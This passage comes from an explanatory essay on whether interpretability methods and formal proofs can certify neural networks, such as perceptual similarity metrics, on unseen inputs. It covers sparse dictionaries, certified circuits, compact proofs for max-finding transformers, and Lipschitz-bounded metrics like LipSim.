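The researchers measured the gap in two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. They trained the dictionaries on ordinary text, then tested them on later web pages, financial filings and prompts that tend to make language models state falsehoods. Some of the dictionaries came from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use a layer's input to reconstruct its output. The largest possible gap is about 11.3 when r = 64.

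| Dictionary | Familiar text | Later web pages | Financial filings | Misleading prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| Pythia, transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
| Pythia, sparse autoencoder | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

The GPT-2 transcoder's overlap with the active subspace falls from about 73% on familiar text to 22% on the misleading prompts (100% means that the subspaces coincide). The sparse autoencoders had large gaps even on familiar text, so new inputs explain only a small part of their gaps on the misleading prompts.

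The gap may also overstate what a dictionary leaves out, because it compares only the 64 directions in which the dictionary is strongest. GPT-2's dictionaries have 24,576 directions in a 768-dimensional space, so together those directions can probably represent activity in any direction.

A larger gap also doesn't always go with a worse explanation. To test whether a dictionary identified the features that matter, Lim and colleagues removed the 32 most important ones and measured how far the model's score for its answer fell, where a larger drop is better. For the GPT-2 transcoder, the drop was 1.03 on the financial filings and 0.74 on the misleading prompts, although the gaps were nearly equal. Drops on different kinds of text may not be strictly comparable, but the gap alone evidently doesn't determine them.

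### A repair that needs the new inputs

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, Lim and colleagues' method for updating a dictionary, first rotates the dictionary's directions into the new active subspace, choosing the rotation that changes them least. It then refits the directions so that the features firing on the new text rebuild its activations more accurately. The same features fire as before, with the same strengths. The next table gives the results for the GPT-2 transcoder on the misleading prompts. The researchers used r = 32, so the largest possible gap is 8.

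| Version of the dictionary | Faithfulness gap | Effect of removing top features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation closed the gap completely but made the explanation much worse. It put the directions in the right region without matching them to the features that fire. Doing both worked best and beat the strongest rival method, which scored 0.92. Training a transcoder from scratch on the new kind of text gave only 0.53. But rotation alone outperformed the other methods for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, where the subspace was much larger, at 512 directions.

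A repaired dictionary may also need new labels. In one prompt where GPT-2 predicts the word "American", three features together pushed slightly away from nationality words in the original dictionary, and towards them in the repaired one. The features fired equally strongly in both dictionaries, but their directions had changed. Lim and colleagues note that preserving activations doesn't guarantee that the features keep their meanings.

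The repair takes less than three seconds for either model and needs no labels, but it does need samples of the new text. The researchers used 2,000 prompts to estimate the active subspace and usually another 2,048 sets of activations for the refit. The method is therefore practical once a new kind of input has arrived. A certificate, however, has to cover such inputs before anyone has them, and any samples builders generated in advance would include only the changes they had thought of.

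### Mechanisms that predict mistakes

Explanations can also work well on changed inputs, and the best evidence comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one of its tasks, the language model Llama 3 8B must determine whether an item's price falls within a given range. A correct procedure compares the price with both ends of the range. To find the part of the activations that carries an intermediate result of this procedure, the researchers copied candidate parts from one question into another and checked whether the answer changed as the procedure predicts.

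They then used that part to judge answers to new questions. They copied it from the new question into several familiar questions that the model had answered correctly, and checked how often the outputs still matched the procedure's predictions. If the outputs usually matched, the model was probably following the same procedure on the new question, and its answer was probably right.

The table compares this check with the model's own confidence on four of the ten changes the researchers tried. The last two columns give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table uses the best of several versions of the confidence score.

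| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after (%) | Confidence | Mechanism check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, new currency format | 96, 91 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Working out who received something, names in another language | 98, 83 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90, 78 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exams, distracting text | 65, 55 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

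The mechanism check was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and it improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Many internal features predicted correctness on familiar questions, but only a few still did after the changes, generally those with a causal effect on the answer. This supports the fourth premise, because it means experiments on familiar inputs can help identify the features that will remain informative on others.

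The researchers had chosen changes that left the right procedure the same; a price range, for example, works the same way in lira as in dollars. They also knew the structure of the tasks in advance, and the check gained less on the exam questions, which cover many subjects and share little beyond their multiple-choice format. The earlier forecasts by Li and colleagues did not require running the network on the new inputs, but they also concerned tasks whose possible rules were known.

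A similarity metric could perhaps use a check of this kind to withhold a distance when its usual mechanism isn't at work. That might prevent many divergences in practice, but not all, since a score of 0.86 means that some wrong answers look more trustworthy than some right ones.

### A guarantee about the explanation

A circuit is a part of a network that is sufficient for some task, such as recognising crocodiles. To find one, researchers typically run the network on a set of crocodile pictures and keep the neurons that matter most. Swapping a few pictures for equally good ones can change the resulting circuit considerably. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against this.

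For image networks, their method repeats the search 1,000 times, each time deleting every picture with probability p = 0.6. It certifies a neuron as part of the circuit if the neuron's chance of selection is above τ = 0.95, and certifies it as outside if its chance of exclusion is above 0.95. Otherwise it makes no decision and leaves the neuron out. With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions hold for any set of pictures within r edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one picture and

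r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

The formula, in which ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, comes from counting votes. A run deletes all r edited pictures with probability pʳ, and the edits then make no difference to that run. The edits can therefore change a neuron's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. At these settings, a neuron that starts with 95% of the votes is sure to keep at least 55% after one edit but could fall to 31% after two, so the guarantee covers one edit. With more data and other settings, Anani and colleagues extend the guarantee to 59 edits.

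The proof concerns the search for a circuit and does not limit what the network does with an unseen picture. If somebody adds a picture with an unfamiliar mark to the set used in the search, the guarantee covers this edit, so the certified neurons stay the same even if the network uses quite different neurons to process the mark.

Anani and colleagues also tested the circuits on new kinds of pictures. The results are empirical and don't follow from the theorem. For each of 100 ImageNet categories, they found a circuit in the image classifier ResNet-101, switched off everything outside it, and measured how often the circuit correctly classified pictures from that category. The table gives the average accuracy (%) at the circuit size that worked best for each dataset.

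| Test pictures | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| ImageNet-C | 57 | 72 | 92 |
| OOD-CV | 20 | 73 | 93 |
| ImageNet-A | 7 | 60 | 94 |
| ImageNet-O | 81 | 93 | 98 |

The certified circuits kept their accuracy well and were smaller than the ordinary ones. When the researchers repeated the search on the new pictures, the certified circuits generally changed less than the ordinary ones, except on ImageNet-O. This is good evidence that some neurons play a similar role across different kinds of picture.

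The accuracy figures are weaker evidence about the network. The test for each circuit used pictures from only one category, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. An accurate circuit can also misrepresent the network it came from. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the whole network 7%, so they must have disagreed on at least 87% of the pictures. Anyone who used the circuits to predict the network's answers there would usually have been wrong, much like anyone who trusted Friedman and colleagues' version with concentrated attention.

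Certification may leave out the neurons an inspector most needs to see. In the circuit for digital watches, many of the omitted neurons responded to hands and wrists. Removing them gives a cleaner account of what a watch looks like, but the original network still contains them. A metric that used such neurons might rate photographs of bare wrists as too similar to photographs of watches, and the circuit would not explain why.

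### What separated the successes from the failures

Features that researchers chose because they fit familiar data, either by capturing much of its variation or by sorting SQuAD questions well, often did poorly on new data. Features that had passed an intervention test did better. But the successful experiments with Llama 3 also had the advantages that the right procedure stayed the same after each change and that the researchers could run the model on the changed questions.

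Interventions on familiar inputs can't replace those advantages. In the earlier example of a network that counts marks only in night scenes, adding marks to daylight photographs would never change a distance. One pair of night photographs, one with the mark and one without, would reveal the problem, but the inspector would have to think of taking them. Otherwise she would have to find the part of the network that sets how much a mark counts and work out from its weights that the setting depends on the light.

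## Proofs built from an explanation of the whole network

Since 2024, a few researchers have used the weights of small networks to prove how the networks behave, even on inputs nobody has tried. They start with an explanation of how the network works, then calculate how wrong its outputs could be, assuming that everything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. A good enough proof of this kind would establish the second, third and fourth premises together, because it would bound the harm that missed features can do on every input in S.

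### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer with a single attention head. It scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. Each network trained on 384,000 random inputs, less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all possible inputs right.

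In the explanation, the attention head first gives more weight to larger numbers, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1. It then copies the numbers it attends to, raising each one's score in line with its weight. For the input (10, 20, 50, 49), 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets nearly all the rest, so 50 should end up with the highest score.

Other parts of the network have small effects. A number's position slightly changes how much attention it gets, and the last number also affects the output through a route that bypasses the attention head. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only one input in 7,000. When the researchers switched off the effect of position on attention, average accuracy barely changed (99.93%). That is good evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't rule out inputs on which several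 small effects combine to produce a wrong answer.

### Assuming the worst about everything else

Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, replacing the parts it leaves out with zeros or averages and checking that the network still works. Gross and colleagues use pessimal ablation, which instead sets each unexplained part to the value that most harms the network's performance.

Suppose the explained parts put the right answer 5 points ahead of its nearest rival, and the direct route can change that lead by up to 3 points, depending on the last number. The lead is then at least 2 points whatever the last number is, so one calculation covers all 64 possibilities. If the explained lead were only 2 points, the worst case would be −1, and all those inputs would count as wrong in the proof, even if the network gets most of them right. The share of inputs whose worst-case lead is positive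 is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

Each proof combines a general theorem with a record of a calculation. The theorem establishes that, for any network of this design, the calculation never returns more than the true accuracy. The record shows the result for one set of weights. Nearly all the length is in the record, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations. Proofs range from checking every input, which gives the exact accuracy but is very long, to proving that the accuracy is at least 0%, which requires no calculation.

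One of the proofs in between checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover (10, 20, 50, 30), it checks inputs such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30). If the network is right on all the relevant simplified inputs, it must be right on the original too, roughly because attention takes a weighted average, and a mixture of 10s and 20s can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone.

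Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. They put all numbers well below the largest into one group and assume the worst case for what the network copies from that group. They also count an input as wrong if its second-largest number is too close to the largest. Some replace a table of weights with a simpler one and add an upper bound on the resulting error. The table below gives averages over the 151 networks, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of 2.

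| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Group them and simplify the attention scores | 2²² | 0.675 |
| Group them and simplify the direct route | 2²¹ | 0.633 |
| Group them and simplify both | 2²¹ | 0.610 |
| Group them and simplify the direct route, with a cruder limit on the error | 2²¹ | 0.000003 |

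The second proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every input. It leaves about 790,000 inputs unproven, but a typical network gets only about 13,000 wrong, so the network gets most of the unproven inputs right. The proof also relies more on the network's design than on the two-step explanation. The proofs that depend on the whole explanation guarantee about 0.7 at best, which would be a poor certificate. But among proofs of similar length, networks that fitted the simple account of attention more closely tended to get higher guarantees, so the quality of the explanation still matters.

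The method is more impressive when nobody could check every input. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 20 numbers. Checking all the inputs would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which they estimate is 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3. The proof used for three numbers guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average for these networks and ran in under two minutes.

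Random sampling gave a more accurate estimate, of about 99.5%. But sampling can't identify a group of inputs on which the network never fails, whereas the proof works through the inputs group by group. Its guarantee for a group holds even if an adversary chooses from that group. For these networks, that establishes the fourth premise wherever the proof succeeds. (One gap remains: the proofs treat the weights as exact real numbers, while computers round them. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close it.)

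### Explanations that fail as proofs

A proof can also expose a weak explanation. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine reorderings. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, and doing any two of these reorderings in sequence has the same effect as a single one. Given the two, the network has to name the single one.

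Wu and colleagues combined two earlier teams' differing explanations of such networks. They proposed that the weights encode a small set of points, and that each reordering moves these points into one another's places. To test this, they wrote a program that builds an idealised network following the explanation exactly. The idealised network is so symmetrical that running it once shows how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others for every pair of reorderings. The program then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this difference, the real network must be right.

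The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained, and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking all 14,400 pairs, a difference that hardly matters at this scale. When Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor guarantees, they found that many departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as leaving out some of the terms it requires.

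Wu and colleagues also turned one of the earlier explanations into a proof, which guaranteed 0% for every network. The explanation still describes real patterns in the weights, but it leaves many details open, and the proof had to assume the worst about all of them. They acknowledge that their conversion may have been too pessimistic in places.

The earlier team had supported its explanation with interventions, changing parts of the network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results again seemed to support it. An explanation can therefore pass an intervention test and still be wrong. Their checking program must return a valid lower bound for any explanation it is given, so a false explanation can make the guarantee useless but can't make it too high. None of the labels for sparse-autoencoder features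 had such a safeguard.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to a component that the largest-number networks lack, a layer of units that turn negative values into zero. Earlier researchers had explained the rest of a network that adds numbers on a clock face, but not how this layer contributes. The study formally proves that the layer in effect estimates the area under a curve by adding up strips. Wu and colleagues say this makes it possible to bound the network's error in linear time, so doubling the size of the problem doubles the work.

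### Small errors that compound

Much of the accuracy lost in these proofs comes from combining worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose one part of a network adds y to the right answer's lead and another part subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The two always cancel, but a proof that considers each part separately will assume y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, so it will allow for a 10-point loss that never occurs.

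Gross and colleagues avoid some of this by splitting off the main way one part depends on y and keeping it with the other part. Without this trick, the guarantee of 0.702 in the table falls to 0.349 for about the same amount of computation. The trick works only when somebody knows what the two parts have in common.

The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and simplifying each matrix leaves a small error with no pattern that the explanation could use. The conference slides *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) give an example with a product of four matrices. The error, measured by the largest gap between two entries in the same row, is about 1.8. The upper limit on this error is about 5.7 when calculated from a partial product and about 97 when calculated one matrix at a time.

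Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless error. In practice such errors largely cancel out, but a proof can't assume that they do. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across a network's layers.

A network with many layers makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) works out the problem for a language model with about 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to rebuild a network's activity at many layers at once. Let εₗ be a limit on the difference between the real activity at layer l and the crosscoder's version. If the layer can magnify a difference by at most a factor of K, then

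εₗ = K εₗ₋₁ + (new error at layer l).

If K = 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01, the limit on the error after 12 layers is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41. Embeddings of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart, so for them this limit would not rule out any possible error.

Some of the new error comes from features acting together. For example, if one feature contributes 3 and another contributes −2 to a unit that turns negative values into zero, the unit outputs 1. Separately, the two features would produce 3 and 0, which add up to 3. So someone who knows exactly what each feature does alone can still be wrong about what they do together, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

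The proof in *Interactions between crosscoder features* keeps only the strongest feature at each unit and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total contribution, so the error is large. Adding a training penalty raised that share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. With the penalty, the proof gives useful limits within single layers, but its limits for the whole network are still vacuous, meaning that they add nothing to what was already known. Even a successful proof of this kind would cover only the network's performance on its training data, unlike the proof about the largest of 20 numbers, which covered every possible input.

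Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, but they say that getting informative guarantees for much larger networks, where superposition adds more noise, is an open problem. One possible remedy is to change the network to fit its explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a forthcoming study of this by Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*. For a similarity metric, this remedy might mean training the network to shrink its unlabelled residual. But training would directly shrink the residual only on the photographs used, and a proof would still have to limit it on the others.

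Compounding error would damage a certificate most through the residual. The earlier bound on how far residuals can move a distance applies only if their size is already known. To prove that they stay small for every picture in S, an inspector would have to follow the unlabelled activity through every layer and assume at each one that it interacts with everything else in the most harmful way. The proven limit on a DreamSim residual could therefore be too large to be useful, even if the residual is small on every photograph anyone has tried.

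### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on largest-number networks but doubts that proofs will ever be practical for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the main reason, which is that a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including accidental ones. Ruling these out means proving that something has no structure, which is often very hard. For instance, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though the digits look random and almost everyone expects it to be true.

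ARC proposes making the best estimate by assuming there is no further structure until somebody points some out. For π, this gives an estimate that a tenth of the digits are zeros. A draft by Gabriel Wu applies the idea to one of the largest-number networks. It follows roughly the same steps as the three-number proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst. Its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

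The same reasoning would help with DreamSim's residuals. In the earlier example, the labelled features put two embeddings at a straight-line distance of 0.5, each residual had a squared length of 0.1, and the proven range for the DreamSim distance was 0 to 0.64. If the residuals are unrelated to each other and to the labelled features, they should be nearly at right angles to each other and to those features, as random directions in a high-dimensional space usually are. The squared distance is then about 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.45, and the DreamSim distance is half of that, about 0.225.

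But suppose both pictures carry the same watermark, and it accounts for all of both residuals. The residuals are then identical and cancel out, so the true DreamSim distance is 0.125. The estimate is off by 0.1, twice the gap that DreamSim's training required. The watermark, which is the kind of cue an inspector is looking for, broke the assumption that the residuals were unrelated.

ARC acknowledges that an estimate may have to change when somebody finds more structure, and it hopes to search thoroughly enough to make this unlikely. To judge how much an explanation has captured, it proposes adding two amounts of surprise, both measured in bits: how much the explanation itself had to specify, and how surprising the behaviour still is once we know the explanation.

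Its example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs adds one bit of surprise. Noticing that the final gate outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs reduces the total from 256 bits to about 107. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other half reduces it to 23, because the output then has to be "true".

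This is a sensible way to compare explanations, but it can account only for behaviour included in the calculation. If a watermark appears in none of the pictures studied, its effect on the metric produces no surprising behaviour to explain. Estimates may therefore be very useful for predicting how often a metric will go wrong, but give weaker protection against an image generator that searches for the metric's mistakes. Inspection in general is also limited, because some cryptographic constructions have hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection can find.

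### What a similarity metric would need

To apply the method to a metric, an inspector could follow Wu and colleagues and write down an idealised metric, d̃, that uses only named features. She would then have to prove two limits for every pair in S:

|d(x, y) − d̃(x, y)| ≤ a and |d̃(x, y) − d*(x, y)| ≤ b.

If a + b is no more than ε, no pair in S is a divergence. The first limit concerns only the network and its explanation, and the second concerns how far the idealised metric is from what the builders want.

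Either limit requires an exact description of S. For the largest-number networks, S is every list of four numbers from 0 to 63. The set of colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, is also finite, but its size is a number with more than 360,000 digits. Size alone doesn't rule out a proof, since the largest-of-20 proof covered a set far too big to check one input at a time. Gross and colleagues point out that even some infinite sets are manageable in principle. But "every photograph" has no exact definition in terms of pixels. The inspector could use all possible grids of pixels, most of which look like static, or a smaller defined set, such as 10,000 particular photographs with any of 100 watermarks in any position. A proof for the smaller set would not cover any other photographs.

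She would also need a way to replace this enormous number of pictures with a few worst cases. The researchers could group inputs to the largest-number networks by their largest number because each number is a separate symbol with a known value. A picture is made of pixels, and no single pixel shows whether the picture contains a watermark. The explanation would have to connect patterns of pixels to features and follow those features through every layer, precisely enough to keep a small. Nobody has managed this even for the story-writing model, whose inputs are separate symbols, and DreamSim is harder still because it joins three networks.

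The second limit requires a formula for d*. The proofs by Gross and colleagues depend on such a formula at every step, because they compare the network's answer with the true maximum, which a computer can find for any input. Wu and colleagues could likewise calculate the correct combination of any two reorderings. The builders of a similarity metric have no such formula, so a computer could not check any value of b.

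The inspector could still try to prove a narrower claim that doesn't involve d*, for example that adding any watermark from a defined set to one picture changes its distances by at most τ. The proof would still need a bound on the network's response that doesn't become uselessly large after a dozen layers. Such a bound is easier to get when the pictures in S differ only slightly from one another.

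## Guarantees that cover only some inputs

Guarantees are easiest to prove for pictures that differ only slightly from one another. Researchers have proved such guarantees for networks that process real photographs and text, including a perceptual metric.

### A metric that small changes cannot move far

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built an imitation of DreamSim from layers that never increase a distance. If two inputs to such a layer are 0.1 apart, its outputs are at most 0.1 apart. A stack of these layers has the same property, so the whole network f satisfies

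‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

for every picture x and every change δ. Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz. In the earlier formula for errors that grow from layer to layer, this corresponds to K = 1: a change in the picture may survive all 27 layers, but no layer can magnify it.

LipSim's embeddings also have length 1, so its distance is d(x, y) = 1 − f(x) · f(y). A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, which gives

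|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| = |(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(y)| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

The proof depends only on the design of the layers and the length of the embeddings, so it holds for kinds of pictures that nobody has tested.

Scaling every embedding to length 1 can move short ones further apart. Two embeddings of length 0.1 at right angles are 0.14 apart, but 1.41 apart after scaling. To avoid this, LipSim first adds a constant vector that should make every embedding longer than 1, so that scaling only shortens them. If an embedding is still too short, the proof doesn't apply and LipSim abstains. This never happened on DreamSim's triplets.

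A similar argument protects comparisons. Suppose x₁ is closer to x than x₀ is, by a margin

M = d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁) = f(x) · (f(x₁) − f(x₀)).

Changing x by δ lowers M by at most ‖δ‖ × ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖, so the order cannot reverse as long as ‖δ‖ is below the certified radius

R = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖.

With a margin of 0.2 and a separation of 0.8, R is 0.25. Applying the first bound to each distance separately would give only 0.1, because it would allow the two distances to each change by ‖δ‖ in opposite directions. The formula for R gives a larger value because it accounts for both distances involving the same altered picture.

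Other systems that compare embeddings have similar guarantees. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that a search returns the same results if the query changes by less than m/L, where m is the margin between right and wrong results and L is the most the network can magnify a change. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) derives a radius of the same form for a classifier that compares pictures with stored examples. Training penalizes this network for magnifying changes by more than L near the training data. The penalty encourages the network to stay within that limit but doesn't guarantee it, whereas LipSim's layers limit magnification whatever their weights.

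### How small the covered changes are

A 224 × 224 colour picture contains 150,528 pixel values. Changing them all by the same amount c gives ‖δ‖ = 388c, so a radius of 0.25 allows each value to change by 0.00064, or about 0.16 grey levels out of 255. Image files usually store whole grey levels, so about 4,000 values could change by one level each. A new patch of grass might change a typical value by 30 levels, which makes ‖δ‖ about 46, more than 180 times the radius.

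Better training can't close this gap, because M is the dot product of a unit vector with f(x₁) − f(x₀). R therefore can't exceed 1, which corresponds to a uniform change of 0.66 grey levels. Cosine distances lie between 0 and 2, so the bound of ‖δ‖ on a single distance adds nothing once ‖δ‖ reaches 2, or 1.3 grey levels.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, points out that certification requires choosing a distance on the inputs, because the distance determines what counts as a small change. LipSim uses differences between corresponding pixels, which learned metrics were invented to improve on. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the side hardly alters its appearance but can produce a large δ. Builders would prefer a distance that treats new grass as a small change, but to define one they would have to decide how much grass should matter, which is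 part of d*.

LipSim first learned to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet photographs, then to match people's choices on DreamSim's triplets. The table gives its agreement with people (%) for three versions trained with different margins in the second stage. A comparison counts towards the certified scores if LipSim agrees with people and R is at least the stated radius.

| Margin in training | Unaltered pictures | Certified, radius 0.14 | Certified, radius 0.28 | Certified, radius 0.42 |
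|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.4 | 83.3 | 65.4 | 43.7 | 21.1 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |

DreamSim agrees with people on 96.2% of the same triplets, so a metric with the guarantee agrees with them much less often. Requiring a larger margin raises the certified scores and lowers ordinary agreement a little further. Ghazanfari and colleagues also tested LipSim on images it had not been trained on, the distorted patches that Zhang and colleagues had collected for LPIPS. The middle version agreed with people on 74.3% of those, and its certified score at the smallest radius was 31.7%. The inequality also holds for unfamiliar pictures, but fewer comparisons there are both correct and have a large enough margin to be certified.

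These guarantees cover stability, not correctness. LipSim disagrees with people on about one triplet in seven, and a wrong answer with a wide margin is as stable as a right one. The inequality also sets no minimum distance between dissimilar images, so some patch of static could still be at distance zero from a photograph.

The guarantee can still rule out some divergences. It sets τ, the most an alteration δ can change a distance, to ‖δ‖. If δ is too small for anyone to see, a good judgement about one photograph therefore extends to its near-copies, by the same argument as for texture. The proof does not rely on inspecting the metric, so it would still hold if LipSim matched trucks by their logos, and it would not reveal that LipSim did so.

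### Attacks on DreamSim

DreamSim has no such protection. Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for changes to only the reference picture that would reverse a metric's choice between the two variants. The table shows the percentage of triplets on which each metric still agreed with people, for each upper limit on ‖δ‖.

| Metric | No change | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
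| DINO alone | 94.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| LipSim | 85.6 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.2 | 61.8 |

Changing every pixel by 1.3 grey levels makes a change of size 2.0, and at that size the search could reverse almost every choice that DreamSim had got right. Joining three networks did not protect DreamSim, since DINO alone was more robust at every size. In a second experiment, the researchers took 500 ImageNet photographs and moved each embedding as far as they could with changes of size 1.0. The DreamSim distance between a photograph and its altered copy averaged about 0.6, twelve times the gap that DreamSim's training required, although people would see the same picture. LipSim's distances stayed close to zero.

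When every pixel value could change by up to 0.03 (about eight grey levels), one attack cut LipSim's agreement with people to 15.2%, while a weaker attack with the same allowance left it at 75.3%. Testing with only the weaker attack would have made LipSim look much safer than it is. A certified score can't be inflated like this, because it doesn't depend on how well anyone searched for a damaging change.

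Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, question whether LipSim is good enough to use, given how much agreement with people it loses on unaltered images. They trained CLIP networks on ImageNet pictures altered by up to four grey levels per pixel value to cause mistakes. Without having trained on DreamSim's triplets, one of these networks agreed with people on 91.0% of the test triplets, up from 85.1% before the training. Under attacks of size 3.0, it agreed on 79.7%, compared with 0.1% for the original CLIP.

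The gain is surprising because adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy. The training also seems to help with the metamer problem. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and searched for one whose embedding matched a photograph's. This search produced recognisable pictures with the retrained network but noise with ordinary CLIP. A builder who wanted the better metric would probably choose theirs over LipSim, but it has no certificate, and a stronger attack might lower the 79.7%.

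A later method adds a certificate to an existing encoder such as CLIP without rebuilding its layers. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, replace the embedding f(x) with f̂(x), the average embedding of many copies of x with random noise added. Two nearly identical pictures have nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so their averages can't be far apart. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and let s be (1 + c)/2, where c is the average cosine between the embeddings of the noisy copies and of the clean picture. For any change of size ε, provided that Φ⁻¹(s) is larger than ε/σ,

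cos(f̂(x + δ), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal random number is below t.

If σ is 0.25 and c is 0.9, then s is 0.95, and the cosine stays at or above 0.5 for every change of size up to 0.24. That is about 0.16 grey levels again, and a cosine of 0.5 is already a distance of 0.5. The encoder has to give steady embeddings despite noise with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, so Xia and colleagues attach a small network that removes the noise first. A program also has to estimate the averages from samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Ghazanfari and colleagues object to earlier smoothing methods for this reason and for the computation they require.

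### Proving that a circuit matches its network

Verification tools can also prove claims about a network's insides. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used one to find circuits that provably agree with the whole network throughout a region of inputs. They feed the same picture to the network and to a copy in which everything outside the circuit is fixed at zero. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance, for any picture in small regions around some examples. (The sizes of the regions follow an annual competition for verifiers.)

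The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It leaves a component out only if the verifier can still prove that the remaining circuit agrees with the network. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues also ran the search with agreement checked only on sample pictures, then tested whether the resulting circuits agreed with the network throughout the regions.

| Pictures | Sampled circuits that agreed throughout (%) | Components, sampled | Components, proven | Time per proven circuit |
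|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proven circuits agree everywhere in their regions, and on average they need only one to three more components than those found by sampling. An inspector who relied on sampling would usually get a slightly simpler explanation that failed somewhere very near her own examples. However, the sampled search took less than half a second, and the proof takes thousands of times as long.

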